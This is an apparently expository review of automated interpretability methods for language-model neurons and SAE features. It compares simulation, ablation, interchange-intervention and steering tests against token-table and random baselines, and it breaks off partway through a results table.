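| Simulator | Right explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

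About 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331 came from within passages, so Jev was mostly distinguishing tokens here. The best rule based on a single position shared by all features scored 0.015. These results make it hard to argue that language models ignore explanations when they simulate activations. Chen had no such control for GPT-4's simulator, because the published data contain only the simulator's predictions for the correct explanations.

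In some pipelines, the way excerpts are cut makes the position of the strongest activation predictable. Neuronpedia's stored excerpts for one GPT-2 small SAE are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which falls on the middle token in 91 percent of the activating examples. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the actual activations.

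Fuzzing scores on the same data have a similar weakness. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the explanations averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens its software marked, so Chen had to reconstruct them. If the marks on the wrong examples were in random positions instead, the rule's accuracy would be 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models' average.

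Chen then trained a small language model on these excerpts to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on new features when given their explanations. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83 percent as much. This second model still had the text, so it may have learned which tokens tend to activate features in general, or to favour the middle of the excerpt. On the cleaner passages, the score of the model with explanations fell to 0.193.

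Inflated scores can still rank features roughly correctly. Across the 49 features, Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those on the cleaner passages. Chen found no clear evidence that the position cue changes the ranking.

A shuffled explanation is an easy baseline to beat, though. The explanation "the word 'May'" would beat it for the neuron that fires on the month, but adds nothing to what a token table shows.

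### Explanations of untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues used a different baseline, a network that has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three kinds of randomised copy. The first kind had the weights from before training, the second had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third kept the trained token vectors but randomised everything else. Llama-3.1-70B explained 100 features from each SAE and did the fuzzing test.

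For Pythia-6.9b, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised models overlap across the layers. The gap between trained and randomised models is larger in the smallest models. Scores drop to near chance in a control where each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector.

Some of the explanations fit a feature's strongest examples much worse than a table listing a single token would. In one randomised model, a layer-20 feature fires on the token "Stark" in its three strongest examples, which contain "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its explanation describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another feature fires on "trainers" in its top three examples, where the word refers to coaches, simulation equipment and shoes. Its explanation covers people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations.

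Heap and colleagues also computed each feature's token entropy, which is low when a few tokens account for most of the activation. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models and tended to stay lower in the randomised ones. Features with higher entropy generally had worse explanation scores in the randomised models, but some of the trained model's features had both high entropy and good scores.

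Those features are the most promising for written explanations, but a table can still predict some high-entropy features well. For example, a feature that fires equally on every colour word has high entropy, and a table with a row for each colour would predict it perfectly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely run their methods on randomised networks for comparison. It warns about effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. Similarly, a written explanation's good score can be misleading if a token table would have scored just as well.

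### Measuring what an explanation adds to a table

Chen's way of splitting the correlation works for any grouping of positions, because the algebra uses only the group means. Grouping positions by token instead of by excerpt turns $\eta_s$ into η, the ceiling for any predictor that sees only the current token. The second term then covers what a token table could predict, and the first term covers the rest.

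$r_w$ measures whether the simulator predicts higher activations on the occurrences of a token where the neuron is more active. A token table gives every occurrence of a token the same value, so its first term is always zero.

In the earlier example of a neuron that fires on "May" as a month but not as a verb, η is 0.58. The explanation "the month of May" can reach a correlation of 1, with 0.67 from the first term and 0.33 from the second. The explanation "the word 'May'" has a correlation of 0.58, the same as the token table, all of it from the second term.

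An explanation could also have a lower total score than the table and still be useful. If its $r_w$ is positive, adding the simulator's within-token predictions to a table of true means, with the best weighting, gives a correlation of

$$\sqrt{\eta^2 + (1-\eta^2)\,r_w^2}$$

When η is 0.5 and $r_w$ is 0.3, the table scores 0.5 alone and 0.56 when combined with the explanation. When $r_w$ is zero, adding the explanation doesn't improve the table's predictions, even if the explanation scores well by itself.

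OpenAI's published predictions would allow a rough version of this calculation for GPT-4, but ten excerpts per neuron are too few to do it well, since a token that occurs only once has no variation to explain. A proper test would use much more text, with many repeated tokens and few or no excerpts chosen for their strong activations.

Both methods would also need to be tested on text they hadn't used. This is easy to get wrong. For example, Chen found that EleutherAI's current scoring tool had given the explainer 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature. The table could use far more data than GPT-4, which is given only a handful of excerpts. That advantage is fair if the aim is to find the better predictor, because collecting the averages takes little compute.

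A written explanation therefore has to beat a token table on ordinary text, or improve the table's predictions when combined with it. Beating a shuffled explanation or a rule that ignores the text is necessary but much easier. For a neuron that fires on one word in every context, η is close to 1 and the best an explanation can do is name the word. An explanation can add far more for neurons that depend heavily on context, like the ones OpenAI found that fire on similes.

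## Swapping and replacing neuron values in GPT-2 XL

OpenAI and Huang et al. both ran causal tests of GPT-4's explanations. OpenAI replaced a neuron's activations with those GPT-4 predicted from the explanation. Huang et al. replaced them with the neuron's values on a different input, and used this test to compare GPT-4's explanations with token-correlation ranking.

### Replacing activations with simulated ones

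OpenAI's ablation score measures how well the simulated activations can stand in for the real ones. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\left(m(x,\, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\right)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\left(m(x,\, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\right)\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities at every position of a text $x$. The neuron $n$ takes the simulated activations $s(x)$ in the numerator and its mean activation $\mu$ everywhere in the denominator. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. AvgJSD is its average over the positions in a text, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts.

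Suppose the model's output diverges by 0.0020 on average when a neuron is held at its mean activation, and by 0.0015 when the neuron's activations are replaced with simulated ones. The ablation score is then 1 − 0.0015/0.0020 = 0.25. A perfect simulation scores 1, one that does only as well as the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

The simulator's predictions run from 0 to 10, so researchers have to convert each prediction $s(x)$ to the neuron's scale. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, write the conversion as $c\,s(x) + d$. OpenAI calculated $c$ and $d$ from the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Oikarinen and Weng searched for the values that gave the best ablation score, which raised the scores noticeably but took more compute.

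OpenAI found that the simulation score was a reasonable substitute for the ablation score. A short calculation shows why the two should be related. Let $\rho$ be the simulation score and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the neuron's activation. If $c$ and $d$ minimise the squared error, the simulated activations have a mean squared error of $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$, and the constant $\mu$ has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in activation. If the output is also about equally sensitive to the neuron at every token, then

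$$\text{ablation score} \approx 1 - \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma^2} = \rho^2$$

A simulation score of 0.8 corresponds to an ablation score of 0.64, but the average simulation score for GPT-2 XL's neurons, 0.151, corresponds to only 0.02. This fits Oikarinen and Weng's report that most explanations in OpenAI's results had ablation scores very close to 0 on random text.

Oikarinen and Weng's own experiments were on image models. In ResNet-50, they found a clear quadratic relationship between the correlation and ablation scores. Their ablation score uses the absolute change in the model's loss, which is proportional to the error in the activation rather than to its square, so the expected score is $1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Their best method had an average correlation of 0.377, which gives an expected score of 0.074. They measured 0.073. The formula underestimates the scores of the weaker methods,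 which were all about 0.02 or less.

They also found that the strongest activations account for little of a neuron's effect. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much the model's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2 percent of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 1.5 percent of its total effect, the top 10 percent for 31 percent, and the top half for 77 percent. Neurons in language models may be different, since many are inactive on most tokens. But GPT-4 saw only a few of each neuron's strongest excerpts, so its explanations could easily miss most of a neuron's effect on the output.

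### The missing score for token tables

There appears to be no published ablation score for a token lookup table. OpenAI lists its token lookup baselines and its ablation scoring as separate experiments, and Atkinson and Feucht include the lookup table only in their comparison of correlations. They define $\mu$ in the denominator as one mean over all tokens, although their summary calls it "the mean activation on each token", which sounds like a token table.

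The experiment would be easy to run, because a table doesn't need a simulator or rescaling. By the calculation above, a table of true means should score about $\eta^2$. For the neuron that fires on "May" as a month but not as a verb, $\eta^2$ is one third, while a perfect simulation of "the month of May" would score 1.

The real score could be lower than $\eta^2$ if the context-dependent part of a neuron's activation matters disproportionately for predicting the next word. The forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* found such an effect for a model's internal vectors.

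### Replacing many activations at once

OpenAI's test changes one neuron at a time, so the errors in different explanations can't accumulate. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, replaced many units together. They trained a transcoder to imitate the feed-forward block in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. The transcoder has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at any token. They gave Llama 3 8B an explanation of each feature, had it predict the feature's activation at the last token of a text, and put these predictions into Pythia.

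When every feature was simulated, the model's loss was about the same as when every feature was set to zero, and it matched the loss of a version of Pythia 10 to 15 percent of the way through training. The transcoder with its real activations matched a version at 25 percent, so the transcoder caused part of the increase in loss, and the explanations added to it. Each feature is inactive at almost every token, so zero is close to its mean activation, and the result is comparable to an ablation score of about 0 for the whole layer.

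The main problem was false positives. The simulator correctly identified inactive features about 80 percent of the time on average. Even if it were right 99 percent of the time, it would wrongly activate about 330 features at each token, ten times the number that are really active. Paulo and Belrose therefore adjusted the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be. This also set many correct predictions of activity to zero, but without the adjustment the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

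Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4's neuron explanations, which were often too broad. Paulo and Belrose didn't try replacing the simulator with a token table, which would at least predict zero for a feature on any token that had never activated it.

### Swapping 2023 for 2000

An ablation score compares the size of two changes in the output, without predicting what the new output should be. The interchange intervention of Huang and colleagues does make such a prediction. In the example about years, where the model completes both prompts correctly, the test has three steps:

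1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is", called the source input, and record the activations of the chosen neurons at "2000".
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", called the base input, but give the chosen neurons the recorded values at "2023". The later layers continue from the changed state as usual.
3. Check the most probable next token. The intervention succeeds if it is "2001".

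If the model still answers 2024, the swapped neurons don't carry enough of the information about the year to change the answer. An answer such as 2012 also counts as a failure, even though it shows that the neurons affect the output.

In symbols, let $M(b)$ be the model's run on the base input $b$, and let $\tau$ give the answer from a run. If $z$ is the value of neuron $a$ in the run on the source input $s$, the intervention succeeds when

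$$\tau\left(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\right) = \tau\left(M(s)\right)$$

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to think zero is a neutral value for a part of a model. Swapping in a neuron's value from another input has an advantage over setting it to zero, because the neuron does take that value on a real input. But if only some neurons change, the layer as a whole may still be in a state that no ordinary input produces, with some neurons holding their values for 2000 and the rest holding their values for 2023.

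### Twelve tasks

The example about years illustrates the method but isn't one of Huang and colleagues' tasks. Their six concepts cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations, or 27 percent, and each concept has two tasks. The third column below shows how many of the 6,400 neurons in a layer have a matching explanation, on average.

| Concept | Share of explanations | Neurons per layer | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
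| Numbers | 13% | 832 | Unit conversion, numerical comparison |
| Verbs | 9% | 576 | Verb tense, transitive or intransitive verbs |
| Locations | 4% | 256 | Capital of a country, city of a landmark |
| Names of people | 1% | 64 | Gender of a pronoun, place a person governed |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | 19 | Verb tense, next day of the week |
| Plurals | 0.1% | 6 | Agreement with a verb, agreement with a pronoun |

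In the unit conversion task, the model completes "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" with "3.2". In a numerical comparison, it has to identify a birth in 1937 as later than a war in 1935. Verb tense appears twice because the same sentence, "They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also", contains both a verb and time expressions.

For each task, Huang and colleagues filled the template with at least 30 strings and randomly matched the results to make 256 pairs of base and source inputs. For neurons in the first 24 of the model's 48 layers, they swapped values at the tokens that express the concept. For later layers, they swapped values at the last token of the prompt, because earlier research suggested that the relevant information has moved there by then.

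Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of the 256 pairs in which the intervention succeeds. To compare methods of choosing neurons, Huang and colleagues swapped the top $K$ percent of each ranking together:

$$\text{IIA@}K = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\left[\tau\left(M_{\text{top }K\% \leftarrow s}(b)\right) = \tau\left(M(s)\right)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The experiment compared the token-correlation ranking, a ranking by GPT-4's explanations and their scores, and a random order, with $K$ set to 1, 6, 12, 25, 50, 75 and 100. At $K = 100$, the whole layer is swapped, so every ranking gives the same result.

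A ranking is necessary because nobody can test every possible set of neurons. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested all 16,384 combinations of 14 attention heads in GPT-2 small on each of 2,048 pairs of inputs. A layer of 6,400 neurons has $2^{6400}$ combinations, so there may be small sets of neurons with large effects that none of the three rankings would find.

### Token correlation far ahead, GPT-4 level with chance

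Huang and colleagues found that, across the tasks, neurons chosen by token correlation had much higher accuracy than those chosen by GPT-4's explanations. GPT-4's choices did about as well as random neurons, except on numbers, where they did better than random but still far worse than those chosen by token correlation. They conclude that someone who used the explanations to decide which weights to edit would do about as well by picking neurons at random.

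The effects were largest in the first layer. Swapping the top 20 percent of that layer's neurons by token correlation (1,280 neurons) produced 80 percent of the effect of swapping the whole layer. In the middle and later layers, swaps affected the answer only when they covered several consecutive layers together.

Swapping a single neuron's value was not enough to change the answer in any task, but Arora and colleagues have since found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that can change the answer when steered.

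Huang and colleagues present most of these results as curves, so the size of the gap at each value of $K$ is hard to state exactly. The same accuracy also means different things in different tasks. In the pronoun task, "Alice didn't come because" should lead to "she". If half the names are female, about half of the random pairs contain two names of the same gender, and a swap that does nothing counts as a success for those pairs. An accuracy of 50 percent could therefore mean that the neurons have no effect. In the capitals task, almost every pair has two different answers, so a swap that does nothing scores near zero. Comparing each ranking with random neurons on the same task avoids this problem.

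With 256 independent pairs, an accuracy of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The pairs may reuse as few as 30 strings, so the true margin is probably wider. This uncertainty is too small to explain a large gap, but a result described as "about as well as random" could still differ from random by several points.

The accuracy measure can also miss partial effects. If the answer changes only when the swapped neurons carry more than half of the difference between the two inputs, a set that carries 40 percent and a set that carries 5 percent would both score zero. GPT-4's neurons could therefore have more influence than random ones without the test detecting it.

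A graded measure would detect such partial effects. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia-1b chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". They measured the gap $G$ between the log probabilities of the two verbs and calculated how far a swap moves it:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{source}}}$$

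In one test, the average gap was 3.48 for the base inputs, −3.48 for the source inputs and −2.29 after the swap, which gives a sufficiency of 83 percent. A swap that moved the gap only to 1 would have a sufficiency of 36 percent, even though the model would still choose the original verb.

### Neurons chosen on the test inputs

The token-correlation ranking uses the test inputs themselves, whereas GPT-4 wrote its explanations in advance, without knowing the templates. Some of the gap may therefore come from the ranking's better information about the task. OpenAI also warns that its explanations only describe a correlation and could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

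However, the ranking uses only the neurons' activations, not the model's answers after a swap, so a neuron can't rank highly just because it happened to change the answer in a few test pairs. The advantage is that the ranking finds neurons active in this template, some of which might be inactive on the same words in another sentence.

The usual safeguard is to choose neurons on one set of inputs and test them on another. Yao and colleagues chose theirs on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 192 others. The resulting set of 18 neurons and one attention head had a sufficiency of 83 percent on new sentences of the same form, 80 to 89 percent on sentences with relative clauses, and 82 percent on sentences from Wikipedia. A small set of neurons chosen on one template can therefore keep its effect on other kinds of sentences.

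This supports the original result only indirectly. Yao and colleagues selected most of their neurons by estimated effect on the output rather than by token correlation, and added a few by hand. The attention head alone had a sufficiency of 68 percent, so the 18 neurons don't account for the whole effect. One could settle the question for GPT-2 XL by ranking neurons on half of the countries in one template and testing them on the other half in a different template.

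The objection also applies to only one of the two comparisons. The random neurons were chosen without any information about the test inputs, and GPT-4's choices were still no better for most concepts.

### Explanation scores as a ranking

GPT-4's simulation scores weren't designed for choosing neurons, and they don't measure how closely a neuron follows a concept compared with other neurons. A neuron that fires strongly on numbers but also on several unrelated things would score low, while one that fires weakly but only on years could score high, even though the swap might depend much more on the first.

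Some concepts also have too few matching explanations to fill the list. The top 1 percent of a layer is 64 neurons, but an average layer has only about 6 neurons whose explanations mention plurals and 19 whose explanations mention time expressions. The rest of GPT-4's top 1 percent has to come from neurons whose explanations don't mention the concept, which helps explain why these choices do about as well as random ones.

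By these averages, the comparison is fair to GPT-4 only at small $K$, and only for some concepts. The matching explanations last until just after $K = 12$ for numbers, until after $K = 6$ for verbs, and only until $K = 1$ for locations and names of people. Numbers have the most explanations and are the only concept for which GPT-4 beat the random ranking. Having more explanations that mention a concept may simply improve the ranking.

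Even so, a shortage of explanations can't account for the whole result. Each layer had an average of 832 explanations about numbers, yet the neurons GPT-4 chose for numbers still did far worse than those chosen by token correlation. For verbs, which had an average of 576 explanations per layer, GPT-4's choices did about as well as random neurons. The success of token correlation also shows that the activations of many influential neurons correlate with these concepts' tokens. Someone who searches the explanations for neurons to edit would miss any whose explanations don't mention the concept.

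A better test would use all the explanations, including those that don't mention the concept. The simulator could use each neuron's explanation to predict that neuron's activation on every token of the test inputs. Ranking neurons by these predictions would produce the same kind of list as the baseline. This method would need far more compute than token correlation because it requires one simulation per neuron and input, but the comparison would no longer depend on whether GPT-4 used the right word.

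### Telling one year from another

A neuron that fires equally strongly on every year fails this test, even if the model needs it to identify the token as a year. The test can therefore reject the explanation "years", even though that explanation doesn't imply that the neuron distinguishes 2000 from 2023.

Gurnee and colleagues, for example, found a neuron in a GPT-2 model that lowers the probability of all whole numbers between 1700 and 2050 together. It thus clearly affects whether the model writes a year, but swapping its value between two prompts about years might make every year more or less likely without making 2001 more likely than 2024.

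Huang and colleagues' general definition allows inputs with strings from outside the concept, such as "college" in place of the year. Swapping values between such an input and one with a year would better test a neuron that only detects years. However, they say they drew the strings for their actual tests from the concept itself.

The objection is weaker for concepts with two values. Yao and colleagues found that the ten neurons they chose at the subject's position fire strongly on plural nouns, but about as much on singular nouns as on words that aren't nouns. The explanation "plural nouns" would fit these neurons well and would correctly predict that a swap between "key" and "keys" turns them on or off.

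The token-correlation ranking also doesn't select for neurons that distinguish between years, but it still did well. The objection can explain why some neurons with accurate explanations fail the test, but it doesn't immediately explain why one ranking did so much better than the other.

Activation size may be part of the explanation. Token correlation ranks neurons highest if they fire strongly on the concept's tokens, and in the first half of the model the swap takes place at those tokens. An activation that is usually around 8 can differ more between 2000 and 2023 than one that is close to zero on both. Many of the random neurons, and perhaps many of GPT-4's, may have been almost inactive on the test inputs, so swapping their values would have little effect whatever the neurons represent.

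A stricter baseline would choose neurons at random from those active at the swapped token. If these did nearly as well as the neurons ranked highest by token correlation, the effect would mainly reflect activity at that position rather than selectivity for the concept. Huang and colleagues didn't include this baseline.

In the second half of the model, the swap happens at the last token of the prompt. That token usually doesn't express the concept, and the ranking, as described, prefers neurons with low activation on such tokens. Token correlation therefore seems a poor way to choose neurons for those layers, and the strong results in the first layer are more informative about how well it works.

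### Tokens or concepts in the first layer

The first-layer results may be strong simply because the neurons carry the identity of the token. GPT-2's first two layers contain most of the unigram (single-word) neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found. Replacing the values of thousands of first-layer neurons at "Canada" with their values at "France" could have almost the same effect as changing the word in the prompt. The model would then give the capital of France even if none of these neurons represented countries in general.

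Yao and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-1b. At the subject's position, they excluded the first layer's feed-forward block from their analysis because replacing its activations with averages damaged the model's overall behaviour. They suggest that this layer may construct information about number that later neurons and the attention head pass on.

On this reading, token correlation did well because it finds the neurons that respond to the swapped words. Finding them is still useful for changing how a model treats those words, and GPT-4's explanations failed to do so. But the result is weaker evidence that the chosen neurons represent the concept. A test on countries that weren't used for the ranking would help here too, because neurons that detect only "Canada" or "France" would have little effect on a swap between Peru and Kenya, while neurons that respond to countries in general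 could still affect it.

### Newer models and explainers

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the explanations. Huang and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other architectures. No published study appears to repeat their three-way comparison on a newer model, or on GPT-2 XL with a newer explainer, though later work covers parts of it.

Several studies have found that statistics of a model's activations can identify parts that affect its output. *CausalGym* (2024) tested this with directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. In a task on subject–verb agreement, swapping activations along the direction between two group means had an average effect of 2.85 on an odds-ratio scale, compared with 3.15 for a probe's direction and 0.03 for a random direction. Swapping the entire vector had an effect of 3.28, so the difference of means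 captured most of that effect. The paper didn't compare these methods with written explanations.

*Steering into New Embedding Spaces* (2025) ranked neurons in multilingual models by how well their activations detect text in a particular language, measured by AUROC. Changing the top neurons' activations made the model more likely to write in that language for almost all the languages tested, but changing more neurons made the text less fluent. This supports ranking neurons by activation in models newer than GPT-2, though languages are a much broader target than years or capitals.

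Other recent studies rank neurons by multiplying their activation by the gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if the activation changed. With this method, Yao and colleagues needed far fewer neurons than Huang and colleagues. At one point in Pythia-1b's training, changing 41 of its 131,072 feed-forward neurons at the subject's position was enough to produce at least half the full effect. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post, also reports small sets of influential neurons in Gemma-2-2B. These results suggest that token correlation isn't the best available way to find influential neurons, since it ignores how neurons are connected to the output.

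Newer written explanations have had only a limited causal test. Arora and colleagues used the descriptions that Choi and colleagues produced for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and used their gradient method to find 257 neurons that contributed to the answer. They then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the descriptions. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capital of a different state.

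The descriptions were therefore a fairly good guide to what these neurons do. But the gradient method had already selected neurons with a large effect, and the researchers chose the clearest descriptions by hand. Huang and colleagues had used the explanations to pick neurons from a whole layer, which is a much harder test. Arora and colleagues didn't try to find the 23 neurons by searching the model's 458,752 descriptions for "Texas" or "capital".

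## Steering tests: whether what fires a neuron shows what it does

To steer a model, researchers raise or hold fixed the activation of a neuron or SAE feature while the model writes, and look at how the text changes. In the best-known example, from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, raising one SAE feature turned Claude 3 Sonnet's responses towards the Golden Gate Bridge. The interchange interventions on GPT-2 XL copied a neuron's value from one input to another and checked for a particular answer. A steering test, by contrast, succeeds if the model writes any text about the concept, so it shows whether the neuron or feature pushes the model towards that concept.

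A description of what activates a neuron doesn't by itself predict how the neuron affects the model's output, because a neuron can fire on some tokens and promote others. The OPT neuron that fires on "weather", for example, suppresses that word. Token lookup tables and explanations written from activating excerpts both have this limitation, because they describe only what activates the neuron.

### Three kinds of evidence for a description

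Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether descriptions based on evidence about a unit's output better predict the effects of steering. They compared descriptions that GPT-4o mini wrote from three kinds of evidence.

The usual evidence is activating texts, the excerpts on which the unit fires most strongly. OpenAI's 2023 method also works this way.

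Vocabulary projection uses only the model's weights. Let $v_f$ be the vector that unit $f$ adds to the model's internal state, and $W_U$ the matrix that turns the final state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The projection is

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before this last step. The unit directly promotes tokens with high values in $w$ and suppresses those with low values. GPT-4o mini received the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. The method needs only one matrix multiplication and no text, but it ignores what later layers do with the unit's output.

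Token change measures the effect by experiment. The researchers run random prompts through the model twice, once normally and once with the unit fixed at a high value $m$, and average the change in each token's logit over all $N$ positions:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,\ell_t(i \mid f = m) - \ell_t(i)\,\right]$$

Here $\ell_t(i)$ is the logit of token $t$ at position $i$. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used 32 prompts of 32 tokens each and gave GPT-4o mini the 20 tokens at each end of the list. If a token's logit rises by 2 and another's stays the same, the odds of the first relative to the second become about 7 times as high. Unlike vocabulary projection, this method includes the effects of later layers, but the result depends on the prompts and on $m$.

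### Matching descriptions to steered text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave every description two tests. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the unit's peak activation per sentence is higher on average for the first five.

The output test has three steps:

1. The model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the researchers hold the unit at several different strengths, which produces 12 short texts.
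2. They do the same with two other units chosen at random.
3. A language model acting as judge reads the description and the three sets of texts, and picks the set that matches the description.

The table gives the percentage of descriptions of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct neurons that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. A judge that guesses is right a third of the time.

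| Evidence | Llama neurons | Gemma-2 SAE, residual stream | Gemma-2 SAE, feed-forward | Llama-3.1 SAE, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 85.6 / 36.9 | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 |
| Activating texts, best of many descriptions | 89.8 / 39.0 | – | – | – |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 / 45.8 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 |
| Token change | 74.0 / 43.8 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 |
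| All three, one description | 86.2 / 41.8 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 84.9 / 44.6 | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 |

The usual descriptions of neurons passed the output test 36.9 percent of the time (±1.9 points), barely better than guessing. If the judge recognises some neurons and guesses on the rest, it recognised about 5 percent of them with the usual descriptions and about 19 percent with vocabulary projection. That is a clear improvement, but the descriptions from vocabulary projection still didn't help the judge with about four out of five neurons.

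GPT-4o mini did better on the output test when it received a list of promoted tokens and better on the input test when it received activating texts. A language model wrote all of these descriptions, so their format doesn't explain the gap. The "best of many" row shows the effect of improving the writer instead. It covers descriptions that Choi and colleagues produced with a specially trained explainer and selected by simulation score. These had the highest input score in the table but raised the output score by only 2 points, compared with 9 for switching to vocabulary projection.

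Gur-Arieh and colleagues overstate their results in saying that output evidence does best on the output test for every model and type of unit. For the Llama SAE features, activating texts scored 71.8, well above vocabulary projection (64.2) and almost level with token change (72.0). Combining the evidence helped a lot for Gemma's features, but for neurons no combination beat vocabulary projection alone on the output test.

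The input scores for neurons and SAE features aren't comparable either. A Llama neuron is almost never exactly zero, so even a useless description would pass about half the time. An SAE feature often stays at zero on all ten sentences, in which case its description fails. This probably explains much of the difference between the scores of 85.6 for neurons and 30.3 for Llama's SAE features.

The descriptions also don't distinguish promoting a concept from suppressing it. The judge never received the token lists, so the test can't show whether GPT-4o mini's phrase was better than the list it came from. Most of the input-side studies have the same gap, because they left out the token table.

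### How often the two sides differ

One feature fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and steering it makes the model write about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Neither "business competition" nor "war" would be a good description on its own.

They manually compared two descriptions of each of 100 Gemma features, an input description based on activating texts and an output description based on vocabulary projection, using only descriptions that passed both tests. The two were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, they covered different aspects that made sense together. For another 23 percent, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for the remaining 13 percent there was no clear relation.

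Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found a larger difference. Their agent, DAFI, describes what activates an SAE feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. It tests each description and revises the ones that fail, for up to ten rounds. Of 250 features in Gemma-2-2B, 215 had input and output descriptions that both passed. The two descriptions had different meanings for 70.7 percent of those 215 features.

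For 63.7 percent of the 215 features, the difference was what Liu and colleagues call a shift, where one concept leads to a related one. A feature that fires on tourism promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia", and one that fires on "alone" promotes "horrible" and "cruel". Another 7 percent had no established connection between what fires the feature and what it promotes. One of these fires on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst" and "enquiry".

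The 70.7 percent figure depends on how different two meanings must be to count as a shift. For example, Liu and colleagues count a feature that fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "enacted" and "statutes" as a shift, but many people would describe both its inputs and its outputs as legal language. They sorted the features with help from a language model and reviewed the results themselves, but didn't report how often independent readers would agree. The earlier study's figure of 41 percent similar descriptions comes from a looser comparison of broad phrases. Still, both studies found that the input description often didn't describe the output adequately.

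### DAFI's output scores

To score an output description, Liu and colleagues raise the feature's activation, record which tokens gain and lose probability, and ask a language model which of these tokens fit the description:

$$S_{\text{out}} = \text{Coverage}(h, T^+) - \text{Penalty}(h, T^-)$$

Coverage is the share of the total logit increase across the promoted tokens $T^+$ that description $h$ accounts for. The penalty applies when the description wrongly implies that suppressed tokens $T^-$ are promoted. Suppose a feature promotes "cute" and "lovely" and suppresses "fierce". The description "affectionate words" would score well, while "adjectives for animals" would lose points because it includes "fierce".

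On 100 features, DAFI scored 66.7 percent and descriptions from token change scored 27.8. Much of this gap may come from the extra work DAFI does. It revises its descriptions against this same score, whereas the token-change method writes only one description per feature. DAFI used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, over 150 times as many as token change. In a second model, Qwen3-1.7B, DAFI's output score was 41.7 percent, or 49.0 when it could reuse lessons from the Gemma features.

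A list of the promoted tokens would score 100 percent on this measure, since it covers every token in $T^+$ and none in $T^-$. The score therefore measures how much of the list a short phrase captures. Showing that the phrase predicts anything the list doesn't would require testing both on new prompts.

### Building a token table from short templates

Describing a feature by its inputs usually requires searching a large corpus for texts that activate it. DAFI can instead insert each token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as the beginning-of-sequence marker or "The", followed by the token, and record the feature's activation. This produces a table with one activation per token, measured in an artificial context.

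Liu and colleagues compared this with starting from Neuronpedia's activating excerpts. Their input score combines how often the feature fires on sentences that fit the description with how often it does not fire on sentences that nearly fit.

| Starting evidence | First description | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia excerpts | 82.1% | 91.4% |
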